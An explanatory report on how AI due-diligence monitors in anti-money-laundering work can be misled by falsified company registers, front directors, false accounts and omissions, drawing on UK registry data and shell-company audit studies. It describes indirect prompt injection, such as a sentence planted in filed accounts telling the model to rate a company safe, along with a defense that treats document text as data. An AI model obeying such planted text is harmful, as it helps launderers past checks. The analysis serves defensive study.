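# AI Monitors That Rely on Records Adversaries Can Falsify

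## What does a due-diligence AI read, and who writes it?

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through the financial system until they look lawful. Anti-money-laundering (AML) measures are the laws and controls meant to keep that money out. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) cites a United Nations estimate that 2 to 5 percent of world output, or roughly $800 billion to $2 trillion, is laundered each year. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the common standard for AML law. It adopted its Recommendations in February 2012, last amended them in June 2026, and expects countries to carry them out through their own laws (FATF, 2012).

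Much of this law concerns whom a bank may deal with. Know your customer (KYC) is the legal duty of banks and some other firms to establish who their customers are. In Britain, AML law also covers casinos, estate agents, auditors and art dealers. Due diligence means the checks a firm makes on a customer or partner before and during its dealings with them. When the customer is a company, the bank has to look beyond the listed names and identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Criminals often want to hide that person. They may use a shell company, which has no real business but can still hold accounts and assets, or a front director, a real person listed as running a company that someone else controls.

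Screening compares names with sanctions lists, watchlists and news reports. It also flags politically exposed persons (PEPs), people in high public office and those close to them, whose position carries a higher risk of bribery. Once the account is open, transaction monitoring searches its payments for suspicious patterns.

An AI monitor judges whether a person, company or transaction is acceptable, or flags it for a human. AI companies now publish ready-made monitors. In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released ten templates for financial firms, one of which screens know-your-customer (KYC) files (Quartz, 2026). It is hard to establish how many banks rely on such tools. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating banks' claims of AI adoption skeptically, because the term has no clear definition and the returns are hard to measure.

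### The pipeline

The published designs differ in their engineering, but the order of work is roughly that of a human analyst.

The monitor first collects records, some from the applicant and others from outside sources. The applicant's packet can include documents such as passports, certificates of incorporation, ownership charts, utility bills, employers' letters and audited accounts, all of which are listed in Anthropic's *kyc-doc-parse*, the document-reading step of the KYC screener. For outside sources, Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes connections to Dun & Bradstreet, which sells business-identity data, and to Moody's, whose data cover more than 600 million companies. Commercial databases take much of their company data from public registers, so a database that agrees with a register may just be repeating it. For news, *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media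 Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for a person's name, downloads the pages and stores them in pieces for a language model to consult.

In the next step, extraction, the language model turns the packet into a structured record with fields for legal name, formation date, beneficial owners and their percentages, and source of funds. Anthropic tells the model to leave a field empty rather than guess, and to note obvious gaps, such as an expired passport, a proof of address more than three months old, or a company with no ownership chart. This step does not check any document against the records of the office or bank named as its issuer.

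Then the monitor matches names. Two people can share a name, and one person's name can be spelled several ways, so a match is only a lead. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 simulated KYC cases, each with a fixed right answer. When a name roughly matches a sanctions list, the agent must freeze the case and pass it to a human. When a name matches a politically exposed person but the date of birth and nationality both differ, the agent must clear the match without involving a human. In the model solution, the agent gets the date of birth and nationality from the customer. This is a sensible way to spare honest customers trouble, but it means the facts that clear the match come from the person under suspicion.

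The fourth step builds an ownership graph, a network whose points are people, companies, accounts and addresses and whose links are relations such as "owns" or "shares a phone number with". One use is to compute indirect ownership. A person who holds 65 percent of a holding company that holds 40 percent of the customer has an effective stake of 0.65 × 0.40, or 26 percent. Many countries set the threshold for a beneficial owner at about 25 percent, so this person qualifies. If the first figure were 60 percent, the stake would be 24 percent and the person would fall below the threshold. (Some laws instead treat majority control of the holding company as control of its whole stake.) Li and Wang include this threshold effect in their cases, where lowering a holding company's stake from 26 to 24 percent reverses the correct action.

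For the scoring that follows, Anthropic's *kyc-rules* lists typical factors: the customer's country, the type of applicant, the number of ownership layers, political exposure, screening hits, and how clearly the documents explain the source of funds. These factors lead to a rating of low, medium or high and a recommended next step, which may be to clear the file, request documents, escalate or decline. The web-search agent has the model grade the activity attributed to a person on a finer scale, from 0 to 1.

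Last, the monitor writes a report for a human. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026) states that the company's agents do not approve new customers and that every output requires human sign-off.

Facts can go missing on the way to that report even when every record is true. Li and Wang gave the same cases to a single agent, to a three-stage chain and to a coordinator with subordinate agents, where each component saw only the written summary from the one before. With Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, the chain lost 9 of 16 relevant facts that had to cross two such handoffs, and the coordinator's team lost 22 of 26. With the stronger gpt-4.1-mini, the chain lost 1 of 30 and the team lost 1 of 18. Neither model is a leading one now, and the agents handled only 8 of 596 episodes correctly overall, so the experiment is better evidence of where facts disappear than of how often a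 current system would lose them.

### "The only source of truth"

Nie and colleagues published their own KYC agent, which answers analysts' questions from a graph database through twelve tools. They describe its prompt as a reminder to the model that the database tools are "the only source of truth", though the printed wording is slightly plainer: "Use only information from tool results". Li and Wang's prompt has nearly the same instruction: "Tool results are the only ground truth available to you".

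Such wording makes sense because language models sometimes invent facts, and an innocent customer could lose an account over an invented sanctions hit. But telling the model where to look doesn't make the database correct, and the usual tests don't check whether it is. Nie and colleagues asked their agent 200 questions about some 10,000 synthetic customers and measured, among other things, "faithfulness", or whether each answer rests on the data the agent retrieved. The agent scored 0.95 out of 1 on the simplest questions, though it retrieved only about 8 percent of the evidence it needed about transactions. The reference answers came from the same database, so an agent that faithfully repeated a false entry would have earned full marks. This isn't a flaw in an experiment about retrieval, but a high faithfulness score is no evidence that a monitor can cope with a customer who lies.

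### One customer, five records

Merrowby Trading Ltd, an invented company, is applying for a bank account. According to its paperwork, it was formed in England two years ago to import garden tools, and Daniel Hale is its only director and owner. The company actually belongs to Peter Lorne, who has a conviction for fraud, and Hale collects a monthly fee for the use of his name. The bank's AI monitor has five records to read.

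| Record | Who writes it | Who checks it | What falsifying it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | The company's officers, or an agent they hire | The registrar, to a degree that varies by country | An untrue statement on a form, a small fee and the risk of prosecution |
| Filed accounts | The director, often through an accountant who works from the director's figures | An auditor, if the company is large enough to need one; Merrowby is not | Untrue figures, with the risk that tax returns or bank statements contradict them |
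| Passport scan | The passport office writes the passport; the applicant makes the scan | The passport office, before issue; the bank sees only an image | An altered image, or a real person willing to lend a genuine passport |
| Bank letter | An officer of another bank, from its own files | The other bank; the recipient too, if it asks the issuer directly | An imitation of the letter, or an officer at the other bank who is dishonest or deceived |
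| Press coverage | Journalists, but also publicists and anyone with a website | An editor at a newspaper; nobody on a company's own site | Little for a web page or a paid article, a great deal for a false story in a careful newspaper |

The last column shows what an adversary must spend or risk to falsify each record. This varies widely and depends on both who wrote the record and how it reaches the bank. For example, a letter sent directly by the other bank is hard to falsify, but the same letter sent as an attachment by Hale is about as reliable as Hale's own claims.

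Hale's passport is the best document in the file because a government office with no stake in Merrowby issued it. Under *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations 2017* (2017), a British bank must verify the identity of a person acting for a customer through a reliable source independent of both, and a passport office is a natural example. But the passport doesn't show who owns the company. The FSRC, the financial regulator of Saint Kitts and Nevis, separates proof that a named owner exists from proof that the person meets the definition of an owner. Hale legitimately passes the first check, but for the second the bank has the register entry, which Hale or Lorne wrote.

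The five records also agree with one another, but agreement is independent corroboration only when no single party could have written or influenced all the sources. The register entry, the accounts and the letter all passed through the company's hands, and a trade-press article could have too, if a publicist supplied the text.

### Four kinds of bad input

If the bank letter is an imitation, it is a fabricated record, one made to look as if it came from a source that never issued it. The register entry is a false entry, because the registrar did publish it but the line naming Hale as owner is untrue. The term "falsified record" covers both. The difference matters because close study of a document might expose a fabrication, whereas a false entry appears in a genuine document and only outside knowledge of Merrowby can contradict it.

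An omission leaves nothing to examine. Lorne's name appears nowhere in the file, so the AI screens only Hale's name and finds nothing. It would miss even accurate, detailed newspaper coverage of Lorne's conviction.

The fourth kind is text planted to instruct the AI, such as a sentence in the accounts telling the model to rate the company as safe. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. To counter this, Anthropic's document-reading step labels all input as untrusted and tells the model to treat everything in a document as data to extract, never as an instruction. An audit by the security company Snyk, *kyc-doc-parse* (2026), still rated the risk as medium because applicants' documents feed later decisions.

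If the defense holds, the "untrusted" label stops the model from obeying instructions in the accounts, but the model still copies the turnover figure into the customer's record, and the next step scores that record. Merrowby would probably rate as low risk on Anthropic's typical factors because it is in an ordinary country and has one layer of ownership, no hits, and a clear source of funds with a letter to support it. An honest importer with three layers of family holding companies and a vague account of its start-up money would rate worse. Banks write their own rules and could add tougher ones. Anthropic also leaves approval to a human reviewer, who can apply judgment but has no new evidence if they read only the same five records.

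### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. In this one, the attacker, Lorne, cannot alter the AI model, its training data or its prompt, and he cannot get into the bank's systems. He can write some of the records the model reads, or get other people to write them, and he can leave things out. He may also know roughly what the monitor looks for, since Anthropic's template and its typical risk factors are public, even if a given bank's own rules are not.

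He cannot falsify some of the records himself. Officials write the sanctions lists, and the bank keeps its own ledger of Merrowby's payments, although he chooses which payments to make and how to label them. He might bribe or threaten an official or a bank employee into changing a record, but that would be much harder, and that person could expose him.

The same methods also work against honest companies. A rival can raise a genuine importer's adverse-media score by publishing false stories about it, and the importer may never learn why the bank turned it down.

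## How reliable are company and ownership registers?

Merrowby's register entry probably has more readers than any of its other four records. Banks, lenders and suppliers look it up directly, and commercial databases often copy it. Companies House, a government agency, runs Britain's register. The register held 5.5 million companies in March 2026, and users searched it 16 billion times in 2025, according to *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), an article by the anti-corruption campaign group Spotlight on Corruption.

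### How an entry gets onto the register

A founder can apply to Companies House directly or pay a formation agent, a business that sets up companies for others. The application gives the company's name and address, its directors and shareholders, and its people with significant control (PSCs), the British legal term for beneficial owners. A PSC typically holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence over the company. Each year the company files accounts and a confirmation statement, which declares that its entry is up to date.

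Companies supply the information on the register themselves. Companies House's *Then and now* (2025) describes an old system that relied on trust, in which staff generally accepted documents and published them with limited verification. Registering a company online took no more than 24 hours and cost £50, according to the first strategic intelligence assessment by Companies House (2024). Companies House thought it highly likely that this fee did not deter people who form companies in bulk.

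In 2016 Britain became the first country to publish its companies' owners as open data, which anyone can download in bulk. Two years later the anti-corruption group Global Witness analyzed more than 10 million of these records with volunteer data scientists. Some 87 percent of companies had named at least one owner. More than 335,000 had declared that they had none, which the law allows when, for example, five people hold 20 percent each. Companies House did not question these statements. At one business center in Leeds, 95 percent of the 1,157 registered companies had declared no owner, and a man convicted of fraud and tax evasion was the director of 761 of them.

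Another 10,150 companies had named a foreign company as their owner that was ineligible because its country had no qualifying stock exchange. Nearly three-quarters of those foreign owners were registered or had an address in a secrecy jurisdiction, where laws help owners stay hidden. In 328 cases, the chain of listed owners led back to the company itself.

Global Witness treated these patterns as reasons to look closer, and some had innocent causes. One company had declared no owner although a cabinet minister and his wife each held more than 25 percent of it, and the minister's spokesman blamed an accountant's mistake. More importantly, this kind of analysis finds only entries that look odd. Companies had 1.13 owners on average, so Merrowby, with Hale as its single owner, would have looked normal.

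Even unchecked declarations may have deterred some criminals. Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that often appeared in laundering scandals, had to start naming their owners in June 2017. By the last quarter of that year, new registrations were 80 percent below their peak at the end of 2015. Global Witness credited the disclosure rule, but the peak came eighteen months before the rule, so something else may explain part of the fall.

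### Where falsehood enters

Some entries name people who never agreed to appear. Companies House reported in its assessment that someone had used employees' details exposed in two data breaches to form 1,020 companies without the employees' knowledge. Requests to remove a director's details rose by 183 percent between 2020 and 2023. Only victims who notice the entry can make such a request, so the agency thought the true scale of the misuse was probably much greater. It also found dead people on the register, including some who became directors after they died.

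Someone else's address is even easier to use without permission, because the occupant may not find out until letters arrive. In one case, 11,000 companies registered for VAT, the British sales tax, at a single flat. The flat's owner, who allegedly knew nothing about them, received demands for £500,000.

Criminals also take over existing companies by filing a change of address or director. Companies House caught one group of hijackers when its staff noticed that paper filings from several companies had similar addresses and handwriting. The staff wrote to the companies at their previous addresses, and the replies confirmed that outsiders had made the changes. The replies were independent evidence because the hijackers did not control the old addresses.

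Companies House's own software has also been a weak point. An update in October 2025 introduced a flaw that could have let a logged-in user view another company's record and submit filings on it. The agency closed the service on March 13, 2026, fixed the flaw and reopened three days later. As of March 18, it had received no reports of unauthorized changes.

In other cases the named person cooperates. Law enforcement agencies told Companies House that some people, including foreign students about to leave the country, had accepted payment for the use of their details. They also described crime groups that offered holidays in Britain in return for a visitor's details. Some of those paid had learning difficulties and could not understand a director's duties. These people are front directors, like Hale, and their register entries contain real names, dates of birth and often addresses.

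Formation agents could stop many of these entries, since AML law requires them to check their clients. Companies House suspected that many spend little on checks, because they often form companies at a loss or for free to attract accountancy work. Some do no checks at all. The Insolvency Service, which investigates abusive companies, found that three connected firms had served more than 11,000 companies for overseas clients, mostly in China, without ever registering for AML supervision (*UK business factory linked to registration of thousands of companies*). More than 8,500 of the companies shared one address in South Croydon, where uncollected mail had piled up as high as the letterbox. The High Court closed the three firms in January 2026. In June, two more firms closed after registering over 4,300 companies without the required checks (Solicitors Journal, *Insolvency Service targets fake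 firms operating*).

Software can easily count the companies at an address, but a monitor that flagged every company at a widely shared address would have a high false-alarm rate. Global Witness found more than 208,000 companies at such addresses in 2018, and many honest small firms use an agent's address.

A company that lists its directors truthfully can still file invented accounts. The Insolvency Service's *Five companies shut down for filing false and forged accounts* reports that Supermarket Plus Ltd claimed a turnover of £642 million and a profit of £330 million for 2022, while its stated assets rose from £402,431 to £410 million. Three of the other companies claimed turnovers of between £302 million and £440 million. Investigators found no evidence that any of the five had traded. The High Court closed them on July 31, 2025, and Companies House removed three companies' accounts as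 "factually inaccurate and forged".

These lies were careless. The companies shared addresses and a director or shareholder, their accounts were in poor English, and their assets grew a thousandfold without explanation. A monitor that compared one year's accounts with the next would notice the jump. The fifth company, Montana & Montana, had falsely named the accounting firm PwC as its auditor for several years, which was harder to catch from the accounts alone. PwC confirmed that it had never worked for the company. If Merrowby overstated its turnover by a third and named no auditor, neither comparing accounts across years nor checking with the auditor would catch it.

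### The identity check

Since March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has allowed Companies House, the UK company registrar, to question, reject and remove filings. In the first year, Companies House removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected about 10,200 suspicious applications. It said the false information often involved an innocent person's name or address.

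Mandatory identity checks began on November 18, 2025. New directors must now pass the check before their company can form, and new PSCs have 14 days afterward. Existing directors and PSCs had deadlines spread over the following year.

Companies House's identity check has two steps. First, a person proves their identity and receives a personal code. They can do this through GOV.UK One Login, the government's online identity service, or through an Authorised Corporate Service Provider (a formation agent, accountant or similar firm that Companies House has approved). Second, the person, or the company on their behalf, attaches the code to each position the person holds. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), the system compares the details linked to the code, such as the date of birth, with those on the register,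 and refuses the code if they differ. Neither step tests whether the person really holds the shares or makes the decisions.

Companies House had issued 3.81 million identity verification codes by March 31, 2026, according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). Agents had verified 783,000 people, or about one in five. Under the Companies House guidance for agents, an agent reports which documents it examined, with their numbers and expiry dates, and declares that it is satisfied the person is who they claim to be. The agent does not have to send copies, so the register's "verified" label for these people depends on the agent's own statements.

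Approved agents must be based in the UK, have an anti-money-laundering supervisor and keep records of their checks. By the same date Companies House had removed 56 agents from the scheme and suspended 74. This shows that the agency does act against agents, but the progress report doesn't give the number of people those 130 agents had verified, so it is hard to tell how many codes should be rechecked.

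The check affects each route to a false entry differently.

| Route | What the new rules change | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen name | An impostor must now pass an identity check as the victim | Passing with stolen or forged documents, or through a careless agent |
| Stolen address | Companies House can remove the address and strike off the company | Using the address until someone notices |
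| Front director | The person becomes easier to trace | Passing the check honestly |
| Complicit agent | Agents who verify people need approval and AML supervision | An approved agent vouching for someone falsely |
| False accounts | Companies House can question and remove them | Filing plausible false figures |
| Company listed as owner | No identity check on its officers as of June 2026 | Putting another company between the register and the real owner |

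The last row shows a gap in verification. In January 2026, Companies House staff told a reader of the agency's blog that corporate owners had no verification requirements. In June, Spotlight on Corruption wrote that the government had set no timetable for verifying corporate owners, limited partnerships, or companies that act as directors of other companies.

### The figures after one year

About 90 percent of live UK companies had complied with identity verification rules by November 2026, and Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, according to its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks also led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*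 (2026) puts compliance more exactly at 88.1 percent of companies on November 11, with another 11.4 percent on a route toward compliance or enforcement.

An appointment is one position at one company, so a person with five directorships counts five times. If the percentages apply to roughly 5.5 million companies, 11.4 percent is more than 600,000. Companies House expects every company to have complied, or to be facing follow-up, by the end of March 2027.

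The register will eventually show a public note against anyone whose check is overdue, but the agency hadn't given a start date by November. A monitor can already find overdue checks by comparing due dates with today's date, because each position on the register has either a "Verified" label or a due date.

It is harder to say how much more accurate the register has become. In February 2026 a peer asked the government for its assessment of this. The March reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Companies House* (2026), lists the share of companies with up-to-date confirmation statements, the share of appointments with verified identities, and the number of companies that Companies House has corrected or removed. It also says further measures are in development. None of the three figures estimates how many entries are false. The number of removals rises when the agency searches harder and also when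 criminals file more, so an increase doesn't show that the register has become more accurate. Officials could estimate the share of false entries by investigating who really controls each company in a random sample.

Some companies changed their entries when the checks began. In the two weeks after November 18, 2025, Companies House accepted 18,200 changes to PSC records, 96 percent more than a year earlier. From November 18 to the end of March 2026, companies made 139,000 applications to leave the register, up 24 percent. The agency says the checks prompted people to review their details. Some may instead have replaced a false name with a willing front director, or closed a company that would have failed the check. The totals don't show how common each of these reasons was.

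### Late companies and missing directors

A company cannot file its confirmation statement until every director has passed an identity check, so a company with a director who doesn't exist, or whose name was stolen, should become overdue. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* uses this to look for fraud. Shareflo, which sells software for managing share ownership, examined more than 3 million active private companies. It found 52,397 that were materially overdue on September 1, 2026, had not been similarly late a year before, and had at least one human director. By September 19, 13,401 of them had resolved the overdue filing. Of the 38,996 still late, 5,321 had directors who had all verified themselves elsewhere. The other 33,675 each had at least one director for whom Shareflo found no sign of verification.

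The timing is consistent with the check delaying these companies. The number of companies between one and twelve months late rose by 138.5 percent in a year, while the number with much longer delays hardly changed. The remaining companies were also concentrated in sectors where Shareflo says fraud is most common, such as construction and retail.

But real directors can also be late. A quarter of the original group filed within three weeks. In September 2026 the Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions for breaking the identity rules. *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (Insolvency Service, 2026) covers three directors, two of whom had acted while unverified. Both eventually passed the check, one about nine months after her deadline. Other people struggle with the process. In a comment under the agency's blog post on PSC checks, an 81-year-old director of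 a small property company described six failed attempts.

Shareflo's test for verification "elsewhere" may also miss directors who have verified. A director normally attaches the code when the company files its confirmation statement, so the register might not show that someone has a code if they direct only one company and its statement is late for some other reason. Shareflo says its research doesn't establish that any individual company is fraudulent. Companies House could reasonably investigate the 33,675 companies, and a bank could fairly ask any of them for an explanation, but the number isn't an estimate of fraud. It also leaves out companies like Merrowby, whose front director verified himself on time.

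A government answer from the same year gives a much lower number. In June 2026 an MP asked how many overseas entities had failed to comply with beneficial-ownership rules in 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Companies* (2026), the business minister Blair McDougall replied that Companies House had identified no such cases and issued no penalties for them.

The answer concerns the Register of Overseas Entities, a separate list of foreign companies and other bodies that own land in Britain, so it doesn't contradict Shareflo's count of British companies. The minister attributed the lack of cases to the law, which requires an overseas entity to name its beneficial owners or, if it can't identify them, its managing officers. An entity that names only its officers has therefore complied, at least on paper. By March 2026, Companies House had issued 445 penalty notices to overseas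 entities for failing to register and 111 for failing to update. Those penalties are for missing filings, and the lack of cases involving false owners may only mean that the agency has no routine way to find them.

### A verified name and an unknown owner

FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) and the Saint Kitts regulator both separate proof of identity from proof of ownership, and the British check covers only identity.

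Ownership is harder to check because control doesn't have to leave a public record. FATF lists several ways to control a company without a large shareholding, including special voting rights, conditions in a loan agreement, the power to choose senior managers, and personal ties to a relative or associate. It acknowledges that the informal kinds are harder to detect and less likely to show up in the ownership data that registries routinely collect.

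British law allows some of these arrangements. *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*, a page of official guidance for anti-money-laundering inspectors, describes businesses that charge an annual fee to supply nominees, who appear as directors or shareholders on another person's behalf. A property developer might use nominees to buy land without alerting the landowners or rival developers. The real owners can keep control of the business and operate its bank account. Companies House lists nominees "without distinction", so a nominee's entry looks the same as that of someone who runs the company.

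Hale can therefore follow all the identity rules. He proves his identity with his own passport, receives a code, attaches it to his positions as director and PSC, and gets a "Verified" label for each. The director entry is accurate, since he is legally a director and has a director's duties, but the PSC entry is false because he doesn't own Merrowby. An AI monitor that interprets "verified" as "verified owner" would treat the false entry as more reliable than it did before the reform.

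The check still makes Lorne's scheme harder, because he can no longer just write a stranger's name on the form. He needs a real person who will prove their identity to the government and remain easy to find if the company commits a crime, and that person may well charge more or refuse. The code should also help Companies House spot people who front many companies. In 2018 Global Witness complained that the register had no unique identifier for each owner, which made it hard to count the companies each person controlled. Even so, it found more than 9,000 companies whose listed owners each controlled more than 100 companies. A front director with only one company, like Hale, would not stand out in such a count. The latest Companies House intelligence assessment, for 2026–27, still lists front directors and complicit approved agents among the common forms of abuse.

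The penalties so far have been small and mostly for offenses other than falsely stating who owns a company. The three directors convicted in September 2026 received fines of £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, for breaches connected with unverified directors and late filing. Hale verified on time and has committed neither kind of breach. His offense would be making a false statement about ownership, and an investigator would need evidence from outside the register to prove it.

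Britain's Money Laundering Regulations forbid a bank from relying solely on the ownership register to verify an owner, and require it to report material discrepancies between the register and what it learns about a customer. These reports give Companies House a source of corrections other than the company itself, but only if the bank learns something new. If an AI monitor compares Merrowby's ownership chart with its register entry, the two will match because Hale or Lorne supplied both, and the bank will have nothing to report.

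### The United States and the European Union

Other countries' registers differ in who must declare an owner and who may read the declaration. In the United States, states register companies but generally don't record who owns them. The 2021 Corporate Transparency Act was meant to fill this gap by making companies report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The reports were never open to the public, though banks were to have access with the customer's consent.

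In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim final rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name owners who were US persons. Under that rule, if Merrowby were a Delaware company, there would be no federal ownership record for Hale to falsify or for a bank to check his claims against, so the bank would have to start from whatever Merrowby told it.

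The European Union kept its ownership registers but limited who can read them. A 2018 directive had required member states to open ownership information to the general public. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register because it seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. A 2024 directive gave access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and civil-society groups that work on money laundering, and gave member states until July 2026 to put the access rules into law. It also lets registrars inspect a company's premises to check who owns it, which goes further than Britain's comparison of names and dates of birth.

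Banks in the EU kept their access for due diligence after the ruling, so a bank's AI monitor can still look up an owner. The ruling mainly affected outsiders who might find errors in the data. Global Witness argued that it could detect the ownership loops and the cluster in Leeds only because anyone could download the whole British register. Someone who had to show a legitimate interest and search for one company at a time would be unlikely to notice that 761 companies with no declared owner shared a director.

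## How often do firms accept customers they cannot identify?

A false entry on the register does little for Lorne unless other firms will deal with Merrowby. Governments usually judge whether KYC rules work by reading one another's laws or counting prosecutions, but neither method shows how many customers got past the checks unnoticed. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, measured this by posing as customers.

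### The first round

In 2010 and 2011, for the study reported in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed firms that form and sell shell companies. Nobody keeps a full list of such firms, so they ran Google searches for every country and found 3,773, nearly half of them American. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants, each with a common man's name from his supposed country. Every consultant wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his business confidential. Nearly every email also asked the price and which identity documents the firm would need.

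The researchers varied the rest at random. Eight consultants came from rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway and New Zealand, and their plain emails served as the baseline. Eight came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, where bribes are common. Four were citizens of places chosen to suggest a risk of terrorist financing, such as Yemen, and worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other emails mentioned the FATF rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because firms received emails at random, a clear difference in the replies had to come from the email itself.

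If a firm didn't answer within about a week, the researchers wrote again, and if a reply didn't mention identity documents, they asked about them directly. Two people coded each exchange separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. They coded a reply as compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, usually a passport; as partially compliant if it asked for weaker identification; and as non-compliant if it would form the company without any identification. The other two categories were refusal and no response.

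"Non-compliant" firms fell short of the FATF standard but did not necessarily break local law, since many countries, including the United States, did not regulate them.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports 7,146 approaches and 2,781 replies in this round. In 616 cases the firm offered a company without asking for identification. That is 22 percent of the replies and 8.6 percent of the approaches.

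In the international sample, firms made offers without requiring identification about as often to procurement consultants from corrupt countries (8.9 percent of approaches) as to the baseline consultants (8.7 percent). The rate for charity consultants was 5.4 percent, so firms did react to signs of terrorist financing, though one told such a customer that it could arrange anonymity for an extra $25. Mentioning the FATF rules made no clear difference. In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, cut the rate from 11.1 to 7.6 percent, so a familiar enforcer may matter more than an international standard.

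All 616 are offers to form a company. The researchers never bought one, because signing legal papers under a false name would have been a crime. Some firms might have asked for a passport later, though Sharman's earlier work suggests that few would have. *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (Sharman, 2010) describes trying to form companies without proof of identity and then open bank accounts for them. According to *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), he followed 45 firms to the final step, and none changed its first answer. He formed three of the companies, in his own name.

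The coding also sets a low bar, since a firm passed by asking for a document, whether or not it could spot a bad one. An adversary with no documents could use 22 percent of the replies. One with a willing front director like Hale, who would send a certified copy of his passport, might be able to use as many as 73 percent, because 2,034 of the 2,781 replies offered a company on some terms.

### Tax havens and rich countries

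The researchers summarize these results with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to be offered a company without being asked for identification. The count is one divided by the share of approaches that end in such an offer, so a share of 5 percent gives a count of 20. A low count means untraceable companies are easy to get.

Findley and colleagues put the count at 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in the other rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though their later paper gives an OECD figure of about 10. In a related audit of 2,280 emails, all from consultants who claimed to live in rich countries, Allred and colleagues also found tax havens the strictest and OECD countries the least strict. Firms offered a company without asking for photo identification in 4.8 percent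 of approaches in tax havens, 7.9 percent in developing countries and 13.1 percent in OECD countries.

Of 660 replies from US firms, 274 (41.5 percent) offered to set up a company without identification, compared with 16 percent of replies elsewhere. But 78 percent of the emails to US firms got no answer. As a share of all emails sent, the US rate was 9.1 percent and the rate elsewhere was 8.2 percent. A stranger writing to firms at random would therefore have found it only slightly easier to get such a company in the United States, though much easier if they knew which American firms answered foreigners. Firms that specialize in forming companies replied to more than half of the emails, while US law firms replied to about one in six.

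Cost probably doesn't explain why firms in rich countries did poorly, since firms in poorer countries did better. Allred and colleagues suggest that small tax havens comply because they depend on the incorporation business and fear an international blacklist. The sample may make every group look more compliant than it is, because it consists of firms that advertise online, which are easier for the authorities to watch than firms that don't.

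The customer's country is one of the usual factors in AI monitors' risk scores. A monitor that trusted a Delaware company more than a Cayman one would be favoring the place where sellers asked fewer questions. That doesn't make the Cayman company safer, since tax havens may still attract more customers with something to hide. Official grades would not help the monitor much either. Allred and colleagues found that FATF's country grades for customer checks predicted almost none of the difference in how firms behaved, and its grades for ownership information predicted less than 4 percent. Findley, Gullo and colleagues did better with their own database of national laws, which accounted for about 17 percent of the variation between jurisdictions.

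### The second round

Findley, Nielson and Sharman repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues report only percentages for the new round, so the first column below comes from the original experiment's counts and the second from the percentages in their paper.

| Outcome, as a share of approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 61.1% | 61.9% |
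| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, some identification required | 19.8% | 14.7% |
| Offer, no identification required | 8.6% | 10% |

(The paper gives 8.7 percent for the earlier figure in the last row.) Offers that required no identification rose slightly, and offers that required some fell by more. Among the firms willing to sell a company, the share that asked for no identification rose from 30 percent to about 40 percent.

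The figures support only tentative conclusions. The second column adds up to 101.1 percent. For a larger set that includes the emails from a separate bank experiment, the text gives 821 replies requiring no identification out of 18,710 approaches, or 4.4 percent, while the table gives 7.3 percent. The pool of firms also changed between rounds. A more thorough search found over 6,000 firms, some of which may never have dealt with foreigners. Some firms from the first round had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the center of the Panama Papers leak. Nearly half the firms in the first pool were American, so a different national mix could change the average even if no firm changed its behavior.

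The researchers consider the rise too small to rely on. They conclude only that ten years of new rules brought no visible improvement, which the data support. The decade's main reform was public ownership registers, but these accepted declarations without proof, and firms earned credit in the study's coding only if they asked for documents.

### The banks

A shell company needs a bank account before it can move much money, and banks face far more supervision than formation agents. In their next experiment, the researchers set up real companies and asked banks to open accounts for them. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports an early version of the results, based on 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks. Research assistants wrote the emails under their own names and told no lies, partly because lying to a bank can be a crime.

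This time the company's home country signaled the risk. Australia and New Zealand were the baseline, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, and Pakistan represented terrorist financing. Some emails added a sentence, such as one citing the identification rules or one saying that the owner would keep his identity secret. The emails also gave the company's turnover, chosen at random from $500,000, $3 million and $30 million.

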